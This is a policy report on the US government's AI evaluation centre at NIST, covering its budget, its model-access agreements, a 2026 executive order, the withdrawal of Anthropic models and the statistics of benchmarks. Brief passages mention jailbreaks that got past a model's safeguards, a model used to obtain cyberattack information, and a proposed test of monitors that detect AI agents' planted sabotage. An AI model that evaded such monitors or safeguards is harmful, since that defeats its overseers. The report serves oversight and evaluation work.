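Rough estimates suggest that $10 million would support a research group of 15 to 20 people, although other parts of NIST or other agencies may lend staff. At NIST's average salary, plus benefits of about 37%, an employee costs some $200,000 a year, so the money could employ at most about 50 people, with nothing left for computers, contracts or travel. A more realistic estimate uses the request's total spending per full-time worker, which is about $640,000 in the first year. At that rate, $10 million supports about 16 people. Once all 34 posts were filled,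 the cost per person would fall to about $520,000, which would give 19. Dividing the AI programme's 93 positions in proportion to funding gives 17.

The number of models the centre can test is harder to estimate. If ten of those people tested models in two teams of five, and each team needed two months to examine one model properly for cyber, chemical and biological dangers, the centre could examine 12 models a year. It could examine 24 if the work took one month, and far fewer if each test needed a trial with human participants. NIST expected to publish four evaluation reports in 2027 on the existing budget and eight with the increase, though the centre also tests models without publishing anything. The several American developers that work with the centre release new models throughout the year, and the government also wants assessments of Chinese ones. At 12 models a year, the staff would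 have to choose which ones to test thoroughly and would have little time left to improve the tests.

### Whether NIST can make grants

Section 272 and the AI provision both allow NIST to award grants and contracts. Section 272 also allows cooperative agreements, which are grants in which the agency is substantially involved in the work. NIST describes section 272 and neighbouring sections as the basic authority for its activities and for funding institutions, governments, firms and individuals. A grant for abstract work on alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend) would need some link to measurement or to industry's needs, but there is no cap that would prevent a large programme.

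In fiscal 2025, NIST's laboratory account spent $104.3 million on grants, subsidies and similar payments, 12% of everything the account committed. NIST's programme for small manufacturers spent another $112.7 million, mostly on local advice centres. The laboratory figure was expected to rise to $526.6 million in 2026, but about $406 million of that was earmarks, for which Congress had already chosen the recipients. NIST also expected to commit $6.1 billion in 2026 through the CHIPS programme, which subsidises semiconductor factories and research under a separate law and with separate funding.

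NIST has funded AI work outside its own laboratories. In 2024 it awarded $6 million to Carnegie Mellon University for a joint centre on testing AI systems. In December 2025 it announced $20 million for two centres with MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government. NIST later brought these two centres, which cover manufacturing and critical infrastructure, into the Genesis Mission.

The MITRE agreement is good evidence about what limits the centre, because NIST found twice the centre's annual allowance for an outside AI project that the administration wanted, without new powers from Congress. It is weaker evidence that NIST could run a good grants programme for safety research. NIST picked one large, experienced partner that already worked for it, whereas a grants programme has to attract proposals from people it may not know, judge them and accept that some projects will fail.

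NIST also attracts outside money through its Manufacturing USA institutes, which require partners to at least match the federal contribution over five to seven years. Gates and Szakal listed an AI for Resilient Manufacturing Institute among those NIST expects to support. A similar institute for AI evaluation is conceivable, but the obvious source of matching money would be AI companies, which would then be helping to pay for tests of their own products.

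Lack of money is currently the main limit on the centre's grants. If it gave out $5 million in grants, it would have to halve its spending on everything else, which would leave perhaps eight people to test models. Habit also limits grants. When NIST set out how it would spend an additional $16 million, it put 5% into grants, compared with the 12% that its laboratories as a whole spent on them in 2025. The White House also wanted to cut grants from a base of $41.0 million to $23.5 million across the wider programme that contains AI, quantum science and biotechnology. If Congress doubled the centre's budget without mentioning grants, most of the new money would probably go on staff, contracts and equipment.

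### How DARPA spends its money

DARPA, the Defense Department's agency for risky research, is what many people have in mind when they imagine a government programme on AI safety. It has had around $4 billion a year in recent years, some 400 times the centre's allowance, and runs no laboratories of its own. Nearly all of its money goes to outsiders, under about 100 programme managers who typically serve for three to five years. A programme usually runs like this:

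1. A manager proposes a technical goal that nobody yet knows how to reach, and the agency's leaders approve a budget for a few years.
2. DARPA publishes a call for proposals, to which companies, universities and other laboratories respond.
3. The manager funds several teams that take different approaches to the same problem.
4. A separate group tests the results against targets that the manager set at the start, and the manager can drop a team that misses them.

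DARPA has used this method on problems close to AI safety. Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, which began in 2019, paid for defences against inputs designed to fool machine learning systems. Some teams built the defences, and a separate group that included MITRE built a shared platform for attacking them. AI Quantified, announced in 2024, funds research into mathematical guarantees of what an AI system can and cannot do. Programmes like these typically cost tens of millions of dollars in total, so a single one can cost more than the centre receives in two or three years.

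The centre could not copy this with its present budget. Funding several teams on the same problem means expecting most of them to fail, which would be hard to justify to the committees that give the centre its $10 million. It could still do the testing in the fourth step, since that is measurement, and NIST has tested other teams' work for defence and intelligence research programmes before. Separate testing also helps to reduce bias, because the people who built a defence have an interest in finding that it works.

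The agency that runs the programme could provide the money. Agencies already pay NIST in this way on a small scale. The Justice Department, for example, transfers $1.5 million a year to it for work on law enforcement standards. If DARPA paid the centre $3 million to test the products of one AI programme, the centre's budget would rise by almost a third without any change in its own appropriation. But DARPA would choose the questions, and many of safety researchers' concerns about consumer products have no military sponsor.

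### The British institute

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, is a better comparison because it does similar work and also cannot force a company to hand over a model. According to ABC News, the American centre's $10 million is about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget, which would therefore be roughly $80 million. Even if Congress granted the whole 2027 request, the American centre would have about a third of that.

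The British institute has more than 100 technical staff. It has advertised research jobs at up to about £145,000 (roughly $190,000), which is close to the top of NIST's scale but far below what AI companies pay. This suggests that salaries are not the main reason the American centre is small. Britain could hire many people at these salaries because it had the money for many posts. The institute also started in 2023 with a promise of £100 million and strong backing from the prime minister of the time, whereas the American centre has had to operate within a measurement laboratory that was already short of money.

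The British institute also funds outside research. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for work on keeping advanced AI systems under control and acting as intended. Researchers could apply for up to £1 million each, and some also received computing power. Partners, including the Canadian government's AI safety institute, Amazon's cloud computing business, the AI company Anthropic and private philanthropies, contributed money or other support. The fund was then worth about $20 million, or two years of the American centre's budget, though the grants also cover more than one year.

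The fund suggests that a body can support alignment research without being a regulator or a mission agency with a weapon to build. The British government wanted the research and funded it. NIST could make similar grants under its existing powers, at least for projects related to measurement, such as how to tell whether a training method has really changed a model's behaviour or only taught it to do well on the test. The British institute has more freedom to fund work unrelated to measurement.

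Partners' money also carries a risk, because a company that helps pay for alignment research may gain some influence over which projects go ahead, and the institute also tests that company's models. The risk is smaller for a fund that supports general methods than for one that pays for evaluations of particular products. If NIST sought matching money from AI companies, it would have to keep the grants separate from the tests, which would be hard because a group of 15 to 20 people would probably need the same few experts for both.

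## How the centre gets access to companies' models

The centre can test an unreleased model only if the company that built it agrees, because no law obliges a developer to hand one over. Some of these agreements are cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs), contracts under which a federal laboratory and an outside partner do research together. NIST calls the others simply "agreements" and has not published their text.

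### How a CRADA works

Congress created CRADAs in 1986 so that companies could benefit from the knowledge and equipment in federal laboratories. The rules are in section 3710a of title 15, the U.S. Code's *Cooperative research and development agreements*. An agreement comes about roughly as follows:

1. A federal agency permits the director of one of its laboratories to sign. In the centre's case, the agency is the Commerce Department and the laboratory is NIST.
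2. The director finds a partner, which can be a company, a university, another nonprofit, a state or local government, or another federal agency.
3. The two sides choose a specific research project that fits the laboratory's mission. Each promises resources for it, such as staff, equipment, data or the use of a building.
4. The agency's head, if he or she has reserved the right, has 30 days to reject the agreement or demand changes.
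5. The agency keeps a record of the agreement but does not have to publish it.

Under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), the government cannot pay its partner. When the centre and Scale AI built the DualChem chemistry test under a CRADA, for example, the government could contribute its experts' time but not money. But the partner may pay the federal laboratory, which may use the money to hire people who do not count towards the agency's staffing limits. That seems useful for a group of 15 to 20 people, though not if the money comes from a developer whose models they test.

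The partner owns any invention its employees make alone, and normally gives the government a free licence to use it. If a NIST employee makes or helps to make an invention, the partner must get the option of an exclusive licence in an agreed field, and the government may still use the invention. These rules suit a project to develop a new alloy better than a test of an AI model, which seldom produces anything to patent.

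Congress set two rules on keeping information from joint research secret. A laboratory may not disclose trade secrets or confidential business information that it gets from a partner, and this duty has no end date. If the joint research itself produces information that would have been confidential had it come from the partner, the laboratory may protect it for up to five years, even from requests under the Freedom of Information Act. (For some nuclear information the limit is 30 years.) So a developer's account of how it trained a model stays secret indefinitely, while the centre could keep its own test score for that model secret for five years, by which time hardly anybody will be using the model. PolicyRisk's online summary, *Title 15, §3710a*, merges the two rules in a way that could mislead a company's lawyers.

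Congress did not specify whether a partner may read a report before the laboratory publishes it or ask the laboratory to delay publication, so each agreement must settle both questions.

### The agreements in force

NIST has announced agreements with five AI developers, not including Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024, when the centre was still the US AI Safety Institute. MeriTalk reported that the centre has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026.

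| Partner | Form and date | What the public knows of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Memoranda of understanding, August 2024, later renegotiated | Access to major new models before and after release |
| Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | "Agreements", May 2026 | Tests before and after release, and "targeted research" |
| Scale AI | CRADA, February 2025 | Joint work on tests, starting with chemistry |
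| OpenMined | CRADA, first half of 2026 | Little beyond the partner's name and purpose |

When it announced the May agreements, NIST said that its agreements with all five developers allow testing in classified settings and that evaluators from other agencies may take part. It also said that developers frequently supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed. NIST did not disclose how much notice a developer must give, how many days the testers get, who pays for the computing, whether the company may review a report, or how either side can leave the agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing.

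FedScoop reported that Scale AI asked which area of national security its work with the centre should start with, and the government chose chemistry. Scale would not discuss its other work with the centre. OpenMined, a nonprofit, makes software for analysing data without seeing the data. Such software could help with testing, because the centre does not want developers to see its secret questions and developers do not want to give away their weights.

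NIST also lists a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which does much of the government's purchasing, to support the evaluation of AI when agencies buy it. This may be a good source of access, because a company that wants to sell a model has a reason to let the customer test it.

### From request to report

The best public example of a complete evaluation dates from autumn 2024, when Anthropic gave the US institute and its British counterpart early access to an upgraded version of its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two institutes agreed to test the model's abilities in biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development, and how well its safeguards held up. They ran the same kinds of test on earlier and rival models for comparison. The American testers also tried publicly known jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to answer questions it should refuse, and in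 most cases these worked. Anthropic released the model on 22 October, and the institutes published their joint report on 19 November.

Anyone who wanted the results before deciding whether to use the model had to wait until four weeks after its release. The institutes had no power to delay the release, and they noted that they had worked with limited time and resources. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Most presumably followed a similar process, but the centre did not publish reports on them.

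A company can limit a test at several points in this process without refusing anything, most simply by giving the testers little time. Earlier estimates suggested that a team of five might need one or two months to examine a model properly. If a company hands over its model ten days before launch, the testers will run the tests they already have and probably won't build new ones for whatever is new about the model.

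Limits on computing have a similar effect. Suppose a model breaks into a test network on 2% of its attempts. The chance of seeing at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 18% for ten attempts and 87% for 100. With ten attempts, the testers would most likely conclude that the model can't do it, though an attacker who made several hundred would almost certainly get in. A company that hosts the model controls how many attempts the testers can make per hour and how long the model can reason about each one.

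The version tested also matters, because developers keep training and adjusting a model until they release it, and often afterwards. A test of an early version can miss abilities that the model gains in the last weeks before release, or overstate a danger that the company later fixes. An evaluator can record exactly which version it tested and repeat a sample of the tests on the released one, but it needs the company's help to know that the version has changed.

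The centre's testers need a model both with and without its safeguards. They need it without safeguards to measure what it can do, because otherwise they would mistake refusals for a lack of ability, even though a user with a jailbreak could still get the model to do the task. To test the safeguards themselves, they need the same protections the public will have, including any separate filters the company runs around the model.

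The company may also have a say in the text of the centre's publications. CRADAs often include review clauses. The National Institutes of Health's template, for example, gives each side 30 days to read the other's draft, mainly to catch confidential information and inventions worth patenting. It is not known whether the five developers have such a clause. Even without one, the centre would have to remove a partner's trade secrets from anything it published under a CRADA, and the company is the obvious one to ask what counts as a secret.

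### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI, recently got a different and in some ways better kind of access when Anthropic gave it internal data. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examines how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, which nobody can determine by sending questions to a model. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. It also concluded that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

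Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. This is plausible, since a detailed account of what speeds up AI research would be useful to a competitor. But without the redacted evidence, readers can't check whether METR's conclusion of "twice as fast" is right. They can only consider METR's reputation and the fact that it published a finding unwelcome to Anthropic, which supplied the data.

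The centre would have trouble doing better with the same data. METR could negotiate over each redaction and refuse to publish if Anthropic cut too much, whereas a CRADA would require the centre to withhold anything that qualified as a trade secret. But the statute gives a company firmer protection than a contract with a nonprofit does, and the centre can see models from five developers. If it had comparable internal data from all five, it could publish an industry-wide estimate of the acceleration without revealing any one company's figures. Nothing public suggests that the agreements cover such data, and NIST's description of them is almost entirely about testing models.

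### Models that need no permission

None of these limits applies to open-weight models, which anyone can download. The centre has evaluated several Chinese models this way, including Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Its staff can run such a model on their own machines as often as they can afford. They can remove its safeguards with further training to see what it does without them, keep their test questions from the developer, and publish without showing anyone a draft. Other researchers can download the same model and repeat the test, which is much closer to how measurement science normally works.

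The drawback is that the test usually comes after the release, and nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. If testing shows that an open-weight model gives dangerous help with pathogens, the centre can warn hospitals and governments, but no fix can reach every copy. The weights may also not be available to download when the model is released. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published its weights separately. Until the weights were published, an evaluator would have had to send test questions to the company's servers.

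As a result, outsiders can check the centre's findings most easily for Chinese models and least easily for the most capable American models. This is awkward because the centre's tasks include comparing the two, and the public can repeat only the tests of the Chinese models.

### The June 2026 order

President Trump changed the arrangements for American models on 2 June 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave the departments of the Treasury, War (acting through the NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) 60 days to complete two tasks.

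They had to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The partners may have the model well before the public does. An earlier plan had allowed 90 days, according to Mondaq, which publishes law firms' commentary.

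The NSA has the most important role in testing because its director decides which models are covered, though no single agency runs all the testing. The Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's Director, is one of several officials the three departments must consult on the process and the framework. Trump's order does not list NIST among the bodies the NSA director must consult on individual models, and it does not mention the centre. Four weeks before the order, NIST had described the centre as industry's primary point of contact in the government for testing.

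The centre still has its own agreements, and the order covers only cyber capabilities, so the centre remains responsible for chemical and biological dangers, if any agency is. Semafor reported that the framework was expected to mirror evaluations already under way, so the centre's staff may be doing much of the same work as before under rules that other agencies wrote.

Trump's order specifies that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

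Outsiders have not been able to check how the framework works. Officials finished it by the 1 August deadline and went through it with several large technology companies in Washington on 4 August. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the White House had no plans to publish it. On 1 September the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued the Commerce Department, the Treasury and two White House offices for the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November. Keeping test questions classified makes sense for the same reason that NIST withholds the answers to its own tests. It is harder to justify keeping companies that were not at the meeting from knowing what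 they would be volunteering for.

### Two models withdrawn and one delayed

Ten days after signing the order, the administration showed that it could stop a model by other means. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 worldwide on 9 June. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the government acted because Amazon researchers had used the model to get information about carrying out a cyberattack. On 12 June Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

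Anthropic complied with the directive but objected to it. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the technique the company believed had caused the alarm, which was essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic argued that other public models could find the same minor flaws. The directive gave no details of the government's concern, so there is no official account to compare with Anthropic's.

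The company also said it had worked with the US government, the British institute and private testers in the weeks before launch, and that together they had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. The centre seems to have tested the model as well. So Anthropic had done what the voluntary system asks of a developer, but it lost its product three days after launch.

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Lutnick allowed approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. He wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the models, but did not elaborate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models were back on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had added safeguards that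 passed some cybersecurity queries to a weaker model.

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on the same day as Lutnick's letter, but only to a small group of partners. It said it had shown the government its plans and was limiting the launch at the government's request. It added that such arrangements should not become the "long-term default", according to RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm. Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the choice of partners. OpenAI said only that it had told the government about the partners' participation, while Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* called them "government-approved". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

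### The September pact

In late September, the heads of the largest American AI companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Trump announced and called "morally binding". The companies promised to keep internal controls that make their systems behave as intended, and to have outside auditors check them. TechSpot reported that there appear to be no penalties, and that companies seem free to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. Trump also promised a board to oversee the safety of AI tools, but did not say who would sit on it.

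The pact could help the centre or sideline it. A company might choose the centre as one of its evaluators, which would give the centre access to more models. But the company could also fulfil its promise by hiring a private auditor that it can replace, and then tell the centre that the checking has been done. The centre would still be useful for setting out what a competent audit involves, which each auditor can currently decide for itself.

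### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner, a vice president at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, believes that the United States now has, in effect, a licensing system. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the center in August, he argued that the government decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, and that these steps together make a licensing system, though no single one does. He also argued that OpenAI's agreement to limit GPT-5.6 was voluntary only on paper, because OpenAI had just watched the government take a competitor's models off the market. The summary of *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published by Lawfare in October, listed what was still unknown about the framework, including which models it covers and whether it prevents companies from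 sharing models with foreign governments.

People with quite different politics agree with him. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post by the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, called the order a de facto preapproval system and treated the June events as proof.

Just Security, an online law and policy journal, pointed out that the order could not lawfully have created a licensing system, because it invoked no statute that would allow one, and that courts would quickly stop any attempt to run one. On this view, a developer that declines to take part breaks no rule and can release its model. A real licensing system would also include published criteria, an application, a deadline and a right of appeal, and the current arrangement has none of these. Officials have intervened against one developer's models after release and asked another developer to go slowly, but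 both developers had their models on general sale within weeks.

This reply is right about the order but doesn't address the export controls, which do rest on a statute. If a company can't tell foreign users from other users, a ban on foreign users becomes a ban on everyone, and Commerce used licensing terms when it lifted the ban on Mythos 5. The lack of published criteria also helps Conner's side as much as the other, because a developer that doesn't know the standard has more reason to ask permission first.

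Conner is less convincing when he treats the controls as punishment for companies that don't comply with the administration's requests. Anthropic had cooperated on testing before the launch, and a report of a jailbreak apparently prompted the directive. The administration did punish Anthropic over a refusal in February, when the Pentagon labelled it a "supply-chain risk" after it declined to supply a model without limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but that dispute was about military use.

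"Licensing in practice" therefore seems a fair description of the system for the few American companies whose models are very good at cyberattacks. For a smaller developer, or a model that is dangerous only in chemistry, the system still looks voluntary. The government has openly intervened in two launches, which is not much to generalise from.

### Reasons to cooperate and reasons to leave

Developers have several reasons to give the centre access to their models. Government testers may know classified facts about weapons that a company's staff can't lawfully learn, so they can judge whether a model's answer about a pathogen is dangerous or only sounds dangerous. Problems found before launch are cheaper to fix than problems found by customers. A company that helps the centre develop a test also gains some influence over what later counts as good practice. Five large developers already take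 part, so a sixth that refused would have to explain why. Mondaq's commentary cited the risk of national security scrutiny and damage to reputation as reasons why taking part may be close to mandatory.

The burden on companies is smaller in normal times but can grow quickly. Testing takes engineers' time in the busiest weeks before a launch. The Congressional Research Service observed that the government may ask probing questions about a model's design, its training data and the company's own test results. Federal systems that hold such details for several companies would be an attractive target for spies.

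The June events give companies reasons both to share their models with the centre and to hold back. Fear of another export ban makes a company more willing to show officials its model early, so the centre may well find access easier to get than it was in 2025. However, the Commerce Secretary, who signed the letter to Anthropic, also oversees the centre, so a weakness that a company's engineers mention to the centre's testers could become the reason for a directive within days. Reporting systems in aviation and medicine work largely because the people who collect reports of mistakes can't use them to punish whoever made them, and the centre can't promise companies the same protection from its own department.

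A developer that loses trust in the centre will probably cooperate less rather than announce that it is leaving. It can send its model four days before launch instead of four weeks, leave the safeguards on, and answer questions a little more slowly. The centre could still count the evaluation as completed, so the number of completed evaluations would not show that its access had got worse.

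## The measurement research the centre can lead

The centre cannot make companies hand over their models, and on $10 million a year it cannot pay outsiders for much research. But other parts of NIST have influenced whole fields on smaller budgets by running tests that researchers and companies wanted to do well on.

### How a shared test steers a field

NIST says it began measuring automated fingerprint systems in the late 1960s and has since run hundreds of evaluations of thousands of systems. In its most influential evaluations, NIST sets a task, withholds the answers, scores every entry the same way and publishes the results side by side. Entrants pay their own costs.

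The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly evaluation of search technology, grew out of a request from DARPA. In 1990 DARPA asked NIST for a test collection of about a million documents, a hundred times larger than any the public could then use, as NIST recalled in remarks to the conference. Such a collection is hard to use as a test. To score a search program, somebody has to know which documents are relevant to each query, and nobody can read a million documents for every one of fifty queries. NIST's solution was pooling:

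1. Each team runs its program on the same documents and queries, and sends NIST a ranked list of results for every query.
2. NIST takes the top of each list, commonly the first 100 documents, and merges them into one pool per query.
3. Assessors read only the pool and mark each document as relevant or not. Anything outside the pool counts as irrelevant.
4. NIST scores all the lists with the same software, and the teams compare methods at a meeting.

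Pooling relies on dozens of different programs together finding nearly all the relevant documents. Researchers who later checked the pools found that they missed some relevant documents, but that this hardly affected how the programs ranked. The scores were therefore somewhat wrong as absolute figures but still good for comparing programs.

The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which is still running, drew about two dozen teams in 1992 and 93 teams from 22 countries in 2003. *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference (TREC 2025)* (Soboroff and Awad, 2026) describes its main goal as creating the infrastructure for large-scale tests, which includes research on how to evaluate. NIST's overview of the 2025 edition lists a track on "tip-of-the-tongue" searches, where the user can't remember the name of what they want.

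By NIST's account, search programs roughly doubled in effectiveness during the first six years of its Text REtrieval Conference (TREC). A Cornell University team made this comparison possible by running each year's version of its program on the same collections, so easier questions cannot explain the gain. In *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program*, Rowe, Wood and colleagues (2010) estimated that every dollar NIST and its partners invested produced $3.35 to $5.07 in benefits for search researchers. The estimate is rough, because NIST commissioned the study and it relies heavily on researchers' own accounts of how TREC helped them. The cost is easier to establish. Link, Rowe and Wood (2011) put public support for American search research at about $29 million over two decades, or around $1.5 million a year. Many who benefited never entered TREC, since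 anyone can take the test collections and scoring scripts from its website, as NIST noted in a set of slides.

NIST's face recognition tests, which began in 2000, keep the data more secret. Developers send NIST their software, and NIST runs it on millions of government photographs that the developers have never seen. In 2018 Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka of NIST reported on 127 programs from 39 developers. The best failed to find the right person in 0.2% of searches, compared with 4% in 2014. A year later they tested 189 programs for differences between groups of people. Many wrongly matched photographs of two different people 10 to 100 times more often when the people were Asian or African American than when they were white. A buyer who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed this, and developers had little reason to fix it until NIST published the figures.

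These tests worked because everybody agreed on what counted as a right answer and because companies wanted to win. The second condition fails for dangerous capabilities, since no company would advertise first place in a test of how well models help make nerve agents, and a public ranking might show a malicious user which model to choose. Shared tests suit safeguards better, because a developer could be proud of winning and the others would have a score to beat. The centre could, for example, collect records of AI agents at work, plant acts of sabotage in some of them, and invite teams to submit monitors, which are programs that watch an agent and raise an alarm. NIST would score each monitor by the share of sabotage it caught at a fixed rate of false alarms.

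### The AI Technology Evaluation

NIST already has the beginnings of a platform for such a test in its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which is run by its Technology Test and Evaluation Division, not the centre. NIST (2026) set out in a road map how outsiders can take part. Data providers submit a task and a data set that nobody else can get, and learn how leading models perform on it. Model providers submit a model and learn how it compares with others on data it cannot have been trained on. NIST plans a public leaderboard that names each model and reports the uncertainty of each score.

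Although Kelley described the platform as focused on safety analysis, its first three tasks concern quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomic data and events in video, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs*. They measure whether models are useful for science and video analysis, which has little to do with the dangers the centre studies. The platform opened with results from a single model, and NIST intends to expand it in four phases to hundreds of tests, at a pace that depends on its capacity and on how many people take part. NIST also warned against expecting a model's results on the current tasks to be similar on new ones.

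The centre could still use the platform as a data provider. NIST protects submissions as controlled unclassified information, a legal category for material that is sensitive but not secret. That protection would probably be enough for the sabotage records, though not for anything classified. Using the platform would also save the centre's small staff from building and maintaining a second system. A developer that expected to score badly could choose not to take part.

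### Whether a test measures the risk it is named for

A score is valid for a purpose if it reflects what people use it to judge. Madhu Sehwag, who led the DualChem research at Scale AI, told FedScoop that the team wanted to study how much a model could help a novice, but DualChem scores only models' answers. Evaluators with doctorates reviewed its questions, which cover subjects such as molecular design and synthesis procedures.

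DualChem's questions improve on earlier tests, which mostly consisted of openly harmful requests, because an honest chemist might ask them as well as a dishonest one. But the test still lacks evidence that a model with a higher score gives a novice more help. For the model to help, the novice has to ask the right question, understand the answer, obtain the materials and carry out the procedure, and the model has to supply something that a search engine couldn't.

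The centre could test this link by giving four models with very different DualChem scores to separate groups of novices, then setting the novices harmless laboratory tasks that need the same skills. If success rose with the model's score, DualChem would be a cheap substitute for trials with people. If it didn't, evaluators should stop reading the score as a sign of uplift. Few organisations are as well placed to run this experiment, because the centre can get models without their safeguards and NIST employs chemists.

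DualChem's refusal tests need less interpretation because they record the behaviour of interest directly. But the finding that refusals did not track a question's risk depends on the experts' ratings, which differed considerably from the models' own. Reasonable experts could well disagree about whether a model should answer a question about how to synthesise a protein, which is Sehwag's example.

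Keeping the questions hidden protects the test but makes it hard to criticise. Outsiders cannot check all 600 answers for mistakes, and Scale has an interest in the test's reputation, since its head of policy told FedScoop that the company could build similar tests for any subject the government wanted. An audit by a few independent chemists, sworn to secrecy about the questions but free to publish the error rate they found, would address most of this concern at little cost.

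The centre's more general advice on validity is in NIST AI 800-2, its draft guide to automated benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks that a computer can score. NIST issues the 800 series as voluntary guidance for organisations that develop or test AI, and the centre had earlier drafted guidelines in the series on managing the misuse of models. In NIST's summary, the benchmark draft covers three stages: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The order matters for validity because an evaluator who chooses a popular benchmark first and then decides what it shows will tend to claim too much. The centre also acknowledged that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective, and expects to write guides to other kinds of evaluation.

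Other governments have taken up parts of this work. In November 2024 the centre, then the US AI Safety Institute, founded an international network of government bodies whose ten members include Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, according to NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations*. A July 2026 guide by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) links to the American draft and covers practical matters such as debugging an evaluation and drawing out a model's full ability. An evaluator in Singapore who follows the guide will get results that an evaluator in Washington can compare with their own, which is how a standard gains influence without legal force.

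The draft drew mostly friendly comments. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), signed by civil rights groups, praised the effort to make evaluations more valid and reproducible, and asked NIST to strengthen and expand it. The most detailed criticism came from researchers at Princeton, who thought the draft paid too little attention to reliability.

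In August 2026, NIST also published NIST AI 200-2, a draft for organisations that want to test their own systems. It describes a "TEVV-Athlon" (for test, evaluation, verification and validation), a series of events that an organisation designs around its own needs. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) described this as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests. In the draft, NIST's staff discuss Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, concluded that a company should not treat a passing score as the goal. A customised test avoids this problem for a time because developers haven't trained for it, but its results are harder to compare with anyone else's. Developers can train for shared tests, so a laboratory that runs them needs to keep replacing the questions.

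### How far to trust a score

The best score on DualChem is 67%, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 3.8 percentage points. This interval holds if the model answered each question once and the questions are a random sample of the chemistry that matters. Each condition affects the interval's width differently.

Language models partly choose their words at random, so a model can get a question right on Monday and wrong on Tuesday. The variance of a single answer, 0.67 × 0.33 = 0.221, therefore has two parts. One part, B, comes from some questions being harder for the model than others. The other part, W, comes from the model's inconsistency on the same question. With n questions and K runs of each, the variance of the average score is:

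- (B + W/K) / n, for accuracy on all questions like these;
- W / (nK), for accuracy on exactly these questions.

Suppose that three-quarters of the variance is B. The intervals then come out as follows.

| Runs of each question | Margin for these 600 questions | Margin for all similar questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±1.9 points | ±3.8 points |
| 5 | ±0.8 points | ±3.4 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | ±3.3 points |

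Running the same 600 questions repeatedly establishes how well the model does on that test. It hardly helps to estimate how well the model does in chemistry generally, which is usually what people care about, because it gives no information about questions that aren't on the test. An evaluator who wants a narrower interval for the general estimate has to write more questions.

Related questions widen the margin of error further. If the 600 questions consisted of 60 groups of ten, each about one synthesis, a model that misunderstood a synthesis would tend to miss all ten of its questions. Survey statisticians correct for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between answers within a group. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.2, the factor is 2.8. The margin grows from 3.8 points to about 6.3, and the 600 questions are only as informative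 as about 214 independent ones. There is no public information on whether DualChem's questions are grouped this way, so 63% to 71% should be treated as the narrowest plausible interval for the wider claim from a single run.

The centre and NIST's Information Technology Laboratory addressed much of this in NIST AI 800-3, published in February 2026. According to NIST's *New Report*, evaluators often report one figure without saying whether it describes the fixed test or the wider population of similar questions. NIST staff recommend that evaluators state which one they are measuring and use a method that fits it. The usual formula gives a confidence interval that is valid for the wider population but too wide for the fixed test.

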